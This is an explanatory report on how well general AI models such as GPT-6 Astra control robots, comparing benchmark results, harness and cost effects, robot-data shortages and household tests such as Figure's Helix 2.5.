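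Behavior is evidence about whether intelligence can develop only through bodily interaction. If the strong form of that claim were true, a system without a body shouldn't learn to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out its rules and plan accordingly, but Astra does all of this. A defender can correctly reply that Astra learned from text written by people with bodies, but this reduces the claim to a much weaker one, that somebody, not necessarily the AI, needed a body at some point.

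The narrower claim that a system needs physical experience to learn about weight, friction and force could still be true. The ratings give it some support, since the models of 2023 did worst on movement. But neither rating words nor playing a game on a grid involves handling physical objects, so a proper test needs tasks in which a model has to deal with real objects that are heavy, slippery or easy to break.

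## Whether a general language model can control a robot

If software reaches general capability first and robot bodies come later, a model trained in a data center should be able to control a robot with little or no extra training. Researchers can now test this directly. Until the summer of 2026, general language models mostly failed these tests. Since September, GPT-6 Astra has succeeded at much of what researchers have tried, but its results depend heavily on the task, the harness and how long people will wait.

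### From planning steps to choosing movements

In April 2022, Google researchers released SayCan, which used a language model as a planner. Asked to deal with a spill, the model could plan for the robot to find a rag and then go to the spill, but separate software had to produce the movements. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, producing them turned out to be the bigger obstacle. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist likewise said that "ordering the steps is the easy part" and was dubious about language models at this stage for that reason.

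Many robots still divide the work this way. A fast controller, which roboticists call System 1, produces the movements, while a slower model, System 2, decides what the robot should do next. In 2023, Google tried to combine both in one model, RT-2, using 130,000 robot demonstrations. Its largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second. Later VLA models are faster partly because they are smaller. Physical Intelligence's π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement. But it has only 3.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillions for Astra, and small models are less adaptable.

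In July 2026, Anthropic published *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well general models could control robots with and without such a controller. Several models used a simulated arm to attempt kitchen tasks adapted from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models had to choose the movements themselves, the best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of its attempts, and many completed none. Understanding Robots compares this with 86% for MolmoAct, a VLA model. Anthropic had adapted the tasks, so the tests may not have been identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

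The models did better when they could steer a pretrained controller. When the controller handled walking, they could guide a four-legged robot through simple environments. No model ever got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor without a pretrained controller. But newer models were already better at reaching for and grasping objects, and Berman and colleagues expected further improvement.

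It came two months later with Astra. On one task, putting a block into a bowl, Astra succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The result comes from Robocurve, which Y Combinator lists as a start-up building independent benchmarks for real-world robots.

### One turn of the control loop

The largest early test of Astra used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, connected it to the robot through a harness that repeats four steps:

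1. The harness sends Astra the task and a written description of its stages. It adds images from three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist, and the measured positions of both arms.
2. Astra replies with a target for one or both grippers, consisting of a position, an angle and how far to open. For example, it might ask for the right gripper to be open and pointing down, just above a red block.
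3. Conventional software checks that the arm can reach the target, calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there, plans a path and moves the arm.
4. The harness sends new images and reports how far the gripper ended up from its target. Astra then chooses the next target, perhaps lowering the gripper or correcting a miss.

This continues until the robot succeeds, Astra gives up or the attempt reaches a limit. Astra receives no depth measurements, object coordinates or information about its score. Nobody trained it on the test tasks, and it controls the arm without another learned model in between.

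The geometry software in step 3 can move a gripper to a point in space, but it has no procedure for picking up a cup, so Astra has to decide where to approach the cup, when to close the gripper and whether the cup is slipping. Astra never has to control individual motors or keep the robot balanced. The test therefore covers much of what people do with their hands, but little of what their muscles and reflexes do.

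### What happened on RoboDojo

Astra completed 22.48% of the tasks over 2,100 trials, the highest average on the leaderboard, ahead of 40 specialized robot models. The best specialized model, a VLA called DM0.5, completed 19.34%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, used the same harness as Astra and completed 0.88%, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's result.

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
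|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% | 0.00% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 0.00% |
| Long sequences | 8.25% | 19.50% | 0.00% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 1.67% |
| Open-ended | 31.00% | 2.08% | 2.75% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | 0.88% |

Astra did best on tasks where the robot had to understand the instruction and the objects. For example, it arranged number tiles to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialized model succeeded in more than 4.7%. But it never succeeded in inserting tubes into a rack, which the best specialized model did in 59.3% of attempts. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best specialized model. In one recorded failure, the arm knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block.

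Astra's first place on the leaderboard reflects the mix of tasks more than any general advantage in controlling robots. DM0.5 leads in three of the five task groups, and without the open-ended group it would also have had the higher average, at 23.7% to Astra's 20.4%. Understanding Robots makes the same point about individual tasks, and reports that RoboDojo has since put agents such as Astra on a separate leaderboard from robot models. Astra also had written task descriptions, and nobody reran the specialized models with them.

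A finer analysis suggests that Astra's mistakes are mostly physical. Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, had Astra state its intention before each action and then judged whether the action achieved it, across 12 benchmarks. Failed actions were most often failed grasps. Only 0.2% of them involved acting on an object, or in an order, that contradicted the stated intention. This measure can't detect an intention that was itself wrong, so it somewhat overstates how well Astra understood the tasks. (Astra also did the judging, although its verdicts agreed closely with people's on a sample of 400 actions.)

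In the same study, Astra succeeded despite its many failed grasps because it could recover from them. Half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action that it later corrected. Models that learn by imitation tend to do worse after a mistake, because the mistake puts the robot in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover. Astra can detect from the new images that the gripper is empty and try again.

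### Whether the weakness is in the model or the harness

Zhang and colleagues describe Astra's failures as limits of physical common sense, meaning an implicit grasp of contact, force and collisions. If they are right, the failures support the view that a system needs physical experience to learn about such things. But they also admit that they can't tell from their results whether the failures came from missing knowledge, poor perception or an awkward way of controlling the arm.

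*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second explanation by changing the harness and keeping the model. The original harness discards all but the two most recent sets of images and lets each movement finish before Astra sees anything new. Keeping every image and interrupting each movement after about 0.8 seconds raised Astra's RoboDojo score from 29.7 to 38.0. The score includes partial credit, so it is higher than the success rate. On precision tasks, the score rose from 12.7 to 25.0, about the same as DM0.5's.

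Depth information helped even more. The researchers used another model to estimate distances from ordinary camera images, and let Astra run code to convert points in an image into positions in space. With these additions, the score reached 50.3 and the success rate 43.3%, nearly twice the original. Depth images also reduced the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over the 42 attempts the researchers reviewed in detail.

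So missing information about where things were explained a good part of what had looked like a lack of physical common sense. The final figure may be slightly inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose which changes to keep by their effect on the same 111 attempts that produced it. The precision score was still only 29.1 out of 100. Many of the remaining failures were specific to one task, such as an object slipping out of the gripper, and the researchers thought fixing them would take trial and error on each task.

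Memory also depends on the harness. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, tested Astra on RoboMME, a benchmark in which the robot has to remember things like which container hides a cube after somebody has moved the containers. They kept the whole attempt in Astra's context, including a frame from the main camera for every 0.15 seconds. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts, compared with 60.8% for the best system on the leaderboard, which had trained on RoboMME demonstrations.

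People scored 90.5% on these tasks, but they used an easier interface. They chose skills from a list, and a planner carried them out using the exact position of every object. Their score therefore doesn't measure how well they would do with their own hands. Astra's failures were concentrated in two of the 16 tasks. In one of these, the robot must press a button just as a moving cube reaches a target, and Astra succeeded 54% of the time. It often touched the button by accident or pressed it too late, so timing and contact were a problem here too.

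### Demonstrations and ten times the steps

In October, a joint team of researchers changed two of the conditions for RoboDojo and reported a much higher success rate. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers 12 benchmarks and gives Astra's rate on RoboDojo as 81.9%.

First, Astra processed the demonstrations that developers normally use to train specialized models, and produced notes, reference movements, pictures and small programs that it could consult during the test. This is in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples without changes to its weights. Second, the team let each attempt run for up to ten times RoboDojo's usual limit of 500 steps, or about 20 seconds of robot movement.

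The extra steps seem to have helped far more than the demonstrations. Success on RoboDojo roughly tripled when the step limit rose, which implies that Astra's success rate within the normal limit was about 27% with demonstrations, only a little above the 22.48% that Zhang and colleagues measured without them. Demonstrations helped more on SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark whose test tasks closely resemble the examples, raising success on four tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. Zhang and colleagues, who gave Astra one demonstration from a different layout of the same task, found no overall benefit.

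More steps help because Astra has more chances to detect and correct mistakes. In a simulator, this takes only time and computing. The team also tested Astra on eight real robot set-ups, including single and paired arms, a wheeled robot and a humanoid, and found that the same method doesn't carry over. Somebody has to record the demonstrations, which is expensive. A real robot also can't keep trying indefinitely, because its hardware has limits, the work must finish in a reasonable time, and a failed attempt may be unsafe or impossible to undo.

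Zhang and colleagues had already damaged equipment in their own tests on real robots. In a separate part of its November humanoid test, Artificial Analysis told nine models that a simulated dish was fragile, and seven broke it at least once. Astra's 81.9% success rate, which depends on repeated attempts, is therefore a poor guide to how often it would load a real dishwasher without breaking anything, though it is a good measure of whether Astra can eventually work out what to do.

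On the real robots, Astra was good at picking things up from a table and worse with soft materials, precise contact and long tasks. It also moved a camera to get a better view before acting. The team concludes that Astra has largely crossed the threshold of "embodied competence" but not the threshold of practical use.

### Why the RoboLab figures differ

RoboLab is a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* says the company built it partly because developers often test robot models in the same simulated environments they trained them in, which rewards memorization. Sources report at least four different success rates for Astra on RoboLab.

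| Tested by | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Joint team | Normal number of steps | 57.1% |
| Joint team | Up to ten times the steps | 69.2% |
| NVIDIA | Direct control | 66.3% |
| NVIDIA | A persistent session in Codex | 74.8% |

RoboLab has no training set, so the joint team couldn't prepare Astra with demonstrations as it had for RoboDojo. The joint team's two figures differ because of the number of steps, and NVIDIA's two differ because of the harness. NVIDIA got its higher figure with Astra working in a continuing session of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The two teams' harnesses also differ, so the results don't show how much each condition contributes to the gap between 57.1% and 74.8%.

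The last figure, 74.8%, became the best known and is usually quoted beside 51.0% for the best specialized model. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) points out that the 51.0% comes from the leaderboard, not NVIDIA's own tests. The two specialized models that NVIDIA ran scored 36.8% and 28.0%. Astra is ahead under all four sets of conditions, but its lead over the leaderboard's best model ranges from 6 to 24 percentage points.

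The Codex session produced the highest figure, but each success cost about $36.40 in AI processing, compared with $1.96 under direct control. NVIDIA therefore paid almost 19 times as much per success to gain 8.5 percentage points.

### Whole jobs and whole bodies

Most of these tests use robot arms and short tasks. Even the newer models of November 2026 do much worse when they have to control a whole body or finish a long task.

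In the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, each model wrote code to control a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands. The models had five practice runs at each task and could save instructions for themselves. Laurente-Ticong reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and got full marks for playing a toy piano. The nine models got no laundry into the washing machine and placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was again the main difficulty. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without using the fingers.

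A second test, Robots' Last Exam, published on November 28, can help separate the difficulty of controlling a robot's body from the difficulty of the job. It consists of 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and laboratories, such as preparing a drink from start to finish. *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, describes two versions. In one, the models control free-floating grippers and a movable camera. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs this way and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. In the other, the models control a simulated two-armed robot with the usual limits on movement, and none of the nine models completed any of the jobs.

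Having a body clearly makes the work harder, but better robots wouldn't be enough, because the best model failed 11 of the 16 jobs even without one. Models fail partly because an early error can make every later step impossible. When the developers split the work into separate tasks and prepared the starting position of each, Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80, or about 58%. If the steps are independent, a model with that success rate will complete five in a row less than 7% of the time.

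### Speed and cost

Robocurve's bottle test shows that changing the control software can greatly improve results without a new model. With the original software, the arms succeeded in five out of ten attempts, which took a median of 16.6 minutes and cost an average of $164.34. Robocurve then let Astra adjust how fast the arms moved and send several commands at once, instead of waiting for a reply after each one. With these changes, the arms achieved the ten successes that Laurente-Ticong reports, at four minutes and $12.72 each.

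Ten attempts are a small sample. NVIDIA recommends a standard statistical method (Clopper-Pearson) for estimating how much luck could have affected a success rate. By this method, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. Larger samples take a long time to collect on real robots. Pantograph, a robotics start-up, needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials on six robots.

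Specialized models are still far cheaper. In another Robocurve comparison, a trial cost $9.46 with a general model and $0.15 with a specialized one, a 63-fold difference. If the price of running the general model falls tenfold each year, the number of years until the two cost the same is

$$t = \log_{10}\left(\frac{9.46}{0.15}\right) \approx 1.8$$

This assumes that the specialized model gets no cheaper and that the general model uses the same amount of processing per trial. If prices fell only threefold each year, the estimate would rise to about 3.8 years.

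General language models are also much slower than specialized robot models, and a lower price wouldn't change that. Astra took an average of 18.3 seconds per reply in the memory tests and 18.56 seconds in NVIDIA's, about 250 times as long as π0 takes to produce a second of movement. In a Robocurve test, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to remove a piece of paper from a bowl and put a block inside, while a specialized model took seven seconds.

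Much of the research doesn't expose this problem because the simulator pauses while the model computes its response. Berman and colleagues explain that this is a reasonable way to find out what a model could do if it were faster. Outside simulation, an arm bolted to a table can often pause too, but a walking robot can't. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a robot's legs in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Language models manage 0.2 to 0.4 even without reasoning first, so they would have to become 200 to 400 times faster.

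Waiting also causes errors when something other than the robot is moving. In one RoboDojo task, Astra missed an object on a conveyor belt because the object had moved since the images were taken. The joint team therefore built a prototype benchmark in which the world keeps changing while the model computes its next action. The team found that Astra's observations could be out of date before the robot acted on them.

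### Combining a general model with a specialized one

One way around these limits is to let a general model decide what to do and a specialized model make most of the movements. In July, Berman and colleagues found that a VLA supervised by a language model still did worse overall than the same VLA alone, although the best supervisors came close and could help on tasks that the VLA couldn't do by itself.

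By October, adding Astra to a specialized model improved the results. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared the arrangements on 26 simulated tasks. The specialized model was InternW0-Δ, a world action model, which is built on video prediction and forecasts what will happen along with the robot's movements. Astra completed 46.7% alone, and InternW0-Δ completed 49.2%. When Astra could hand control to InternW0-Δ, the pair completed 56.0%. The best specialized model on the leaderboard completed 55.3% without help, so the pair's lead over it is too small to mean much. The pair also used less than half as many tokens per success as Astra did alone.

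The two models did not work together especially well. The specialized model followed the original instruction even when Astra needed it to do only the next part. When Astra took back control, it often let the gripper open, and the robot dropped what it was holding. Better software could probably fix both problems. Precision is a harder problem. Astra alone succeeded in only 11.3% of the tasks that needed precise contact, and adding a specialized model did not solve those tasks.

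Navigation and walking suit this division better. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (September 2026) reports that Astra, paired with pretrained whole-body controllers for a humanoid, beat existing methods on 13 of 30 tasks. Astra also followed spoken-style directions through simulated buildings 92% of the time, but took long detours when it had to search for an object.

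These results partly support the forecast that bodies come later. The general model supplies much of the understanding that robots have lacked, and it learned most of that in a data center. But the fast controller beneath it is still trained on robot data or in a simulator.

### OpenAI closes its robotics team twice

OpenAI's first robotics team trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of 13,000 years of experience. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021), the hand succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time. OpenAI decided to end the work in October 2020, but this became public only the following July. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that a lack of data had held robotics back, and that the company could make faster progress in fields with more data.

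OpenAI formed a new team in 2024 and worked with the humanoid maker Figure until February 2025. In November 2026 it dissolved this team as well. Infobae, citing Fortune, reports that the researchers joined the main research group, while the applied and hardware teams moved to the product organization under Greg Brockman. A spokeswoman said the researchers began the year expecting to build on Sora, OpenAI's video model, but had found that Astra and other general models could be used directly on robots.

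OpenAI presents the change as a way to speed up its work on robots, and Altman wants to show a humanoid in public in 2027. But the company also had financial reasons to reorganize. It had reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and Altman had told staff to give up "side quests". These financial reasons make the decision weaker evidence of what OpenAI believes about general models.

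Roboticists disagree about whether OpenAI is right. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University thinks the decision means OpenAI no longer regards robotics as a special problem. But he thinks small models that run on the robot are still needed, because large ones are slow and require a constant connection. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, also doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks a single large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

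The heads of two robotics companies were more cautious about the general models. Russ Tedrake, of MIT and Walden Robotics, argues that companies like his already have robots working in factories and elsewhere, and can learn from them. Pete Florence of Generalist thinks it is unclear whether any current model will dominate robotics in the long run. Both men sell an alternative to OpenAI's approach, but Shi's objections about speed and connections can be judged apart from anyone's commercial interests, and the measurements support his objection about speed.

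### What Astra may have learned from robots

OpenAI has not disclosed what data it used to train Astra. When Zhang and colleagues say that the model had no robot-specific training, they mean that nobody trained it for their evaluation, and they can't rule out that OpenAI included robot data earlier. The company had a robotics team for more than two years before the reorganization, and Trud's *Разработват човекоподобни роботи с изкуствен интелект* reports that OpenAI was recruiting specialists in teleoperation and simulation, two common sources of such data.

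Another plausible explanation doesn't involve robots. OpenAI's launch videos showed Astra building detailed 3D models of a house and a car transmission, which requires some of the same spatial reasoning as placing a gripper. Anthropic has said that the robotics gains in its own models came from general scaling, and Import AI's *the bitter lesson for robotics ais complete week long programming tasks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they were not "the result of a concerted effort". That makes the same explanation more likely for Astra, but Anthropic's account of its own models can't establish it.

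How far these results support the data-center route depends on what Astra was trained on. If it learned to control a gripper from text, images and computer work alone, then skill at controlling a body can come from general ability, which casts doubt on the claim that such skill needs bodily experience. If it learned from thousands of hours of robot recordings, the results show that large models learn well from robot data, which robotics companies already believed. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them with robot data, and test both on the same arm.

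## What still holds robots back: data, hands and reliability

Far less robot data exists than text, because people have to produce every hour of robot data deliberately. Even with more data, robots would still need hands that can feel what they hold and survive months of use, and they would have to succeed far more often than a good demonstration requires.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial for the journal *Science Robotics*. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. Robots need something different, namely video combined with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest such dataset he knew of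 contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots working in parallel had collected in under a year. At that pace, a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take

$$\frac{100{,}000 \text{ years of data}}{1 \text{ year of data collected per year}} = 100{,}000 \text{ years}$$

The easiest assumption to challenge is that companies will keep collecting data at the same rate. In November 2025, less than three months after the editorial, the start-up Generalist reported in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years. It was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of data every year. At this rate, closing the gap would take roughly 1,700 years, but if the rate doubled every year, it would take less than 11. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually, so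 his figure is more useful as a measure of the shortage than as a forecast.

He also assumes that robots need as much data as language models. They may need less, because developers can start from a model already trained on text and images, or more, because a year of towel folding is much less varied than a year of reading. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of its recordings mattered more than their volume, which suggests that years are only a rough measure of robot data, as bytes were of what a child sees.

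### Ways to produce robot data

Teleoperation produces the data that best matches a robot. Goldberg compares it to puppetry because a person has to choose every movement. This is slow and takes skill, so developers tend to record a few tasks in a few places, and the resulting model may work only there. Epoch AI considers this the main bottleneck. It found in its review of robot manipulation that most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned for a specific task and setting, and it advises against assuming that the skill transfers unless someone has shown that it does.

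Recording people doing chores without a robot is cheaper. Some of Generalist's demonstrators use a pair of handheld grippers, while Figure, the humanoid maker, collects video from phones and wearable cameras for a dataset called Index. Леви, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, cites company figures of more than 86,000 active participants a week and about 35 minutes of new video every second. That is about 35 minutes a day per participant, which is believable, and about 2,100 years of video a year. At that rate, Index would pass Goldberg's 100,000 years in under 50 years.

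However, these recordings of people contain no motor commands, and a person's hand differs from a robot's. When this approach fails, it is typically because the model learns from human and robot recordings separately, so what it learns from people doesn't help it control the robot. Physical Intelligence, the company that makes π0, found that models with little or no pretraining represented human and robot examples very differently. The representations became much more alike as the company added more varied robot data. Recordings of people may therefore be most useful to companies that already have plenty of robot data.

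In simulation, many copies of a robot can practice at once and fall over without breaking anything. Goldberg says this works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. A robot's balance depends largely on its own weight and joints, which engineers can measure, but its grip depends on slight deformations in materials and on friction that changes with microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulation therefore tends to produce a "blind gymnast", a robot that can do a backflip without looking but can't reliably pick up what is in front of it. OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand often failed despite thousands of years of simulated practice.

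The start-up Skild AI has recently gone further with simulated movement. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), Skild's S1 model learned dribbling and kicking from drills based on human examples, then played more than 140 years of simulated soccer against recent versions of itself. Skild reports that S1 can now play against people and other robots in the real world, which requires reacting to a ball and an opponent while staying upright. But soccer tests legs and balance much more than hands, and Humanoids Daily notes that Skild hasn't shown any improvement on commercial tasks.

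Internet video is another large source of data. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, by Goldberg's count, but he thinks researchers are far from recovering precise finger movements from a flat image. World action models, which are built on video prediction, partly avoid this problem. Video seems to be enough for some skills. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure claims that its robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces from human video alone. Navigation depends mostly on what a camera can see, but gripping a glass also depends on how hard the fingers press, which video doesn't record. A model can therefore predict a convincing picture of a grasp that would fail.

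Finally, robots can collect data while they work. Goldberg's examples are Waymo's taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. General-purpose robots aren't yet useful enough to start collecting data this way, and the data covers mainly the job the robot already does. Goldberg recommends starting with narrow jobs, using conventional engineering to make the robots reliable, and then moving to similar jobs. Ambi went from sorting packages to stacking them this way. The plan is sensible for a business, but it's unclear how many such moves it would take to get from stacking packages to cleaning a kitchen.

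### Whether more data brings predictable gains

Scaling laws helped the developers of language models to justify enormous spending. Generalist claims to have found a similar law for robots. It pretrained models on different amounts of its data, then gave each the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. It measured how far each predicted movement was from the recorded one. This error, *L*, followed a power law:

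$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*<sub>c</sub> and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.1 (an illustrative value), doubling the data would reduce the error by about 7%. Halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much, so even predictable progress can require far more data.

A lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee proportionally more successful work. A tiny error at the wrong moment can make a robot drop a cup, while a large one may be harmless if the robot has taken a different route to the sink. Generalist did find that more pretraining raised success rates on real robots, but its best results, up to 99% on some tasks, also required more than 550 hours of data from the tasks being tested. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six and seven billion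 kept improving. This is awkward for robotics because small models are easier to run quickly on a robot.

Generalist presented GEN-0 as the start of a new era and claimed that data no longer limited robotics. According to The Robot Report, the company later acknowledged that GEN-0 did not perform well enough for commercial use. Its successor, GEN-1, was trained on half a million hours of data. In April 2026 Generalist reported that GEN-1, with only one hour of robot data for each task, succeeded 99% of the time on simple tasks where earlier models had averaged 64%.

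By August the task-specific data needed had fallen to seconds. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can copy a task from a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its weights. It averaged a 59% success rate across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. Brief training on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. Generalist says it did not train the model specifically to learn this way. When the company gave the model a demonstration recorded in simulation, the real robot carried out the task, even though the pretraining data contained no simulations. So simulation may be more useful for showing a capable model what to do than for teaching it how objects behave.

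GEN-1.5 is good evidence that broad robot experience makes each new task easier to learn. The tasks are short, though, and Generalist admits that skills learned from one example are more brittle than those learned through further training. Skild also claimed learning from one example in August, when it showed S1 performing unfamiliar tasks after a single video.

An older experiment gives a better idea of which data helps. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence trained several versions of its π0.5 model, leaving out a different kind of data each time. The full model succeeded at 83% of familiar tasks, compared with 82% without images and text from the web and 57% without recordings from robots in other places. The web data mattered more in unfamiliar cases, where the robot followed instructions 94% of the time with it and 80% without it. Leaving out the recordings from other places reduced that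 rate to 33%. These results suggest that web training helps a robot identify what to do in a new situation, but that the robot still depends heavily on varied physical experience. General language models such as Astra have since become much better at controlling robots, so web training may contribute more now.

All these success rates come from the companies themselves, and each company chose its own tasks. The rates support the claim that more data helps, but not a forecast of when a robot will be able to do any household chore.

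### Helix 2.5 in thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure has published the most informative test of whether household skills transfer to new places. To test its Helix 2.5 model, announced on September 17, 2026, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had humanoids tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. It had collected no data in these homes, and its training data for the three tasks did not include the toys, towels or bedding used in the test.

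Figure calls this performance "zero-shot," but only the homes and the objects were new. According to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), the robots had practiced all three chores elsewhere, and Figure used a separately fine-tuned version of the model for each chore.

To find out how much Index contributed, Figure compared two versions of the model. One learned the chores from scratch, while the other first learned from recordings of people in Index. Everything else about the training was the same. The chart that PyTorchKR reproduces gives these results:

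| Task | What the robot had to finish | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Place two pillows and smooth out the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

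(Figure usually gives the lower total as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is closer to 8%.)

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure gave no partial credit in its tests and counted a trial as failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, and the four corners of a folded towel had to be within an inch of one another. The evaluations were blind. No single test task made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the model was not trained mainly on people folding towels.

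If Figure reported the test accurately, it is strong evidence that recordings of people can help a humanoid work in unfamiliar homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently peer-reviewed the results. The comparison also has a weak baseline, because the version that scored 8% had no pretraining, whereas the earlier Helix 02 started from a model trained on images and text. The test therefore shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not whether it is better than the usual pretraining on images and text.

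Figure also claims to have found a scaling law. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the last on eight times as much as the first, and accurately predicted the last model's error from the other three. But the law covers errors in predicting movements. For completed chores, Figure has published only the results with and without Index, and two points aren't enough to predict how much more data it would take to raise the completion rate from 56% to 99%.

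极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes Tony Zhao of the rival company Sunday Robotics, who says that useful work requires both generalization and reliability and stresses that the robot failed in nearly half the trials. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing a competing humanoid system, thinks the results prove that robots trained by imitation can't generalize, because a robot that generalizes should work in a new place every time. Zhao's objection is much stronger than Ensslen's, which goes too far. The robots had never been in these homes, so it is hard to explain a nearly sevenfold increase in success unless something the model learned from Index had transferred.

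The success rate per object gives a better idea of how reliable the robots were. If a room has 14 toys and the robot is equally likely to succeed with each, a 40% chance of finishing the room implies a success rate of about 94% per toy. The same calculation for towels gives about 89% per towel. The robot was probably better with toys than with towels, even though it finished fewer of the toy rooms. To finish 95% of the toy rooms, it would need to succeed with about 99.6% of the toys.

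Sunday reports that its model, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. At that rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time. Even that 96% can't be fairly compared with Helix 2.5's result, because each of Sunday's trials involved a single garment, while Figure's robot also had to put every towel in a basket.

### Touch, hands and weight

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, predicts that today's humanoids will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars going into their training. He argues that no amount of spending on the current approach would work. He expects plenty of humanoids in 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither today's robots nor people.

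His argument is mainly about touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch (Fortune, 2025), and people rely on them to tell when a glass is slipping or a screw has caught its thread. Many start-ups teach robots with videos of people, which leave this information out, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Famed roboticist says humanoid robot bubble is doomed to burst*. Computers became good at speech and images after engineers had spent decades learning to record sound and pictures. Nobody has comparable experience recording touch, so companies can't fix the problem just by collecting more of these videos.

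The argument depends on whether cameras and joint sensors can make up for the missing touch, as they evidently can for some tasks. Helix 2.5 learned from videos of people and then handled towels and bedding successfully more often than not, although a robot can grip a duvet too hard without damaging it. GEN-1.5 is a better counterexample because it can unzip a pouch or twist the lid off a jar, and people recorded some of its demonstrations with handheld grippers that are much simpler than a hand.

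Figure's other reply contradicts Brooks less than it first appears to. In January 2026, *Introducing Helix 02* described a robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher. The Decoder reports that the robot also took a single pill out of a box and dispensed 5 milliliters from a syringe. Its fingertips can detect a force equivalent to about three grams, and cameras in its palms cover what the head camera can't see. Figure got this far partly by adding touch, the sense Brooks thought was missing. A demonstration with a syringe doesn't show how often the robot gets the dose right.

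Brooks's prediction that today's humanoids won't become dexterous now looks too strong, unless "dexterous" means as dexterous as a person. His point about missing data has held up better, because most large datasets of human activity are still video.

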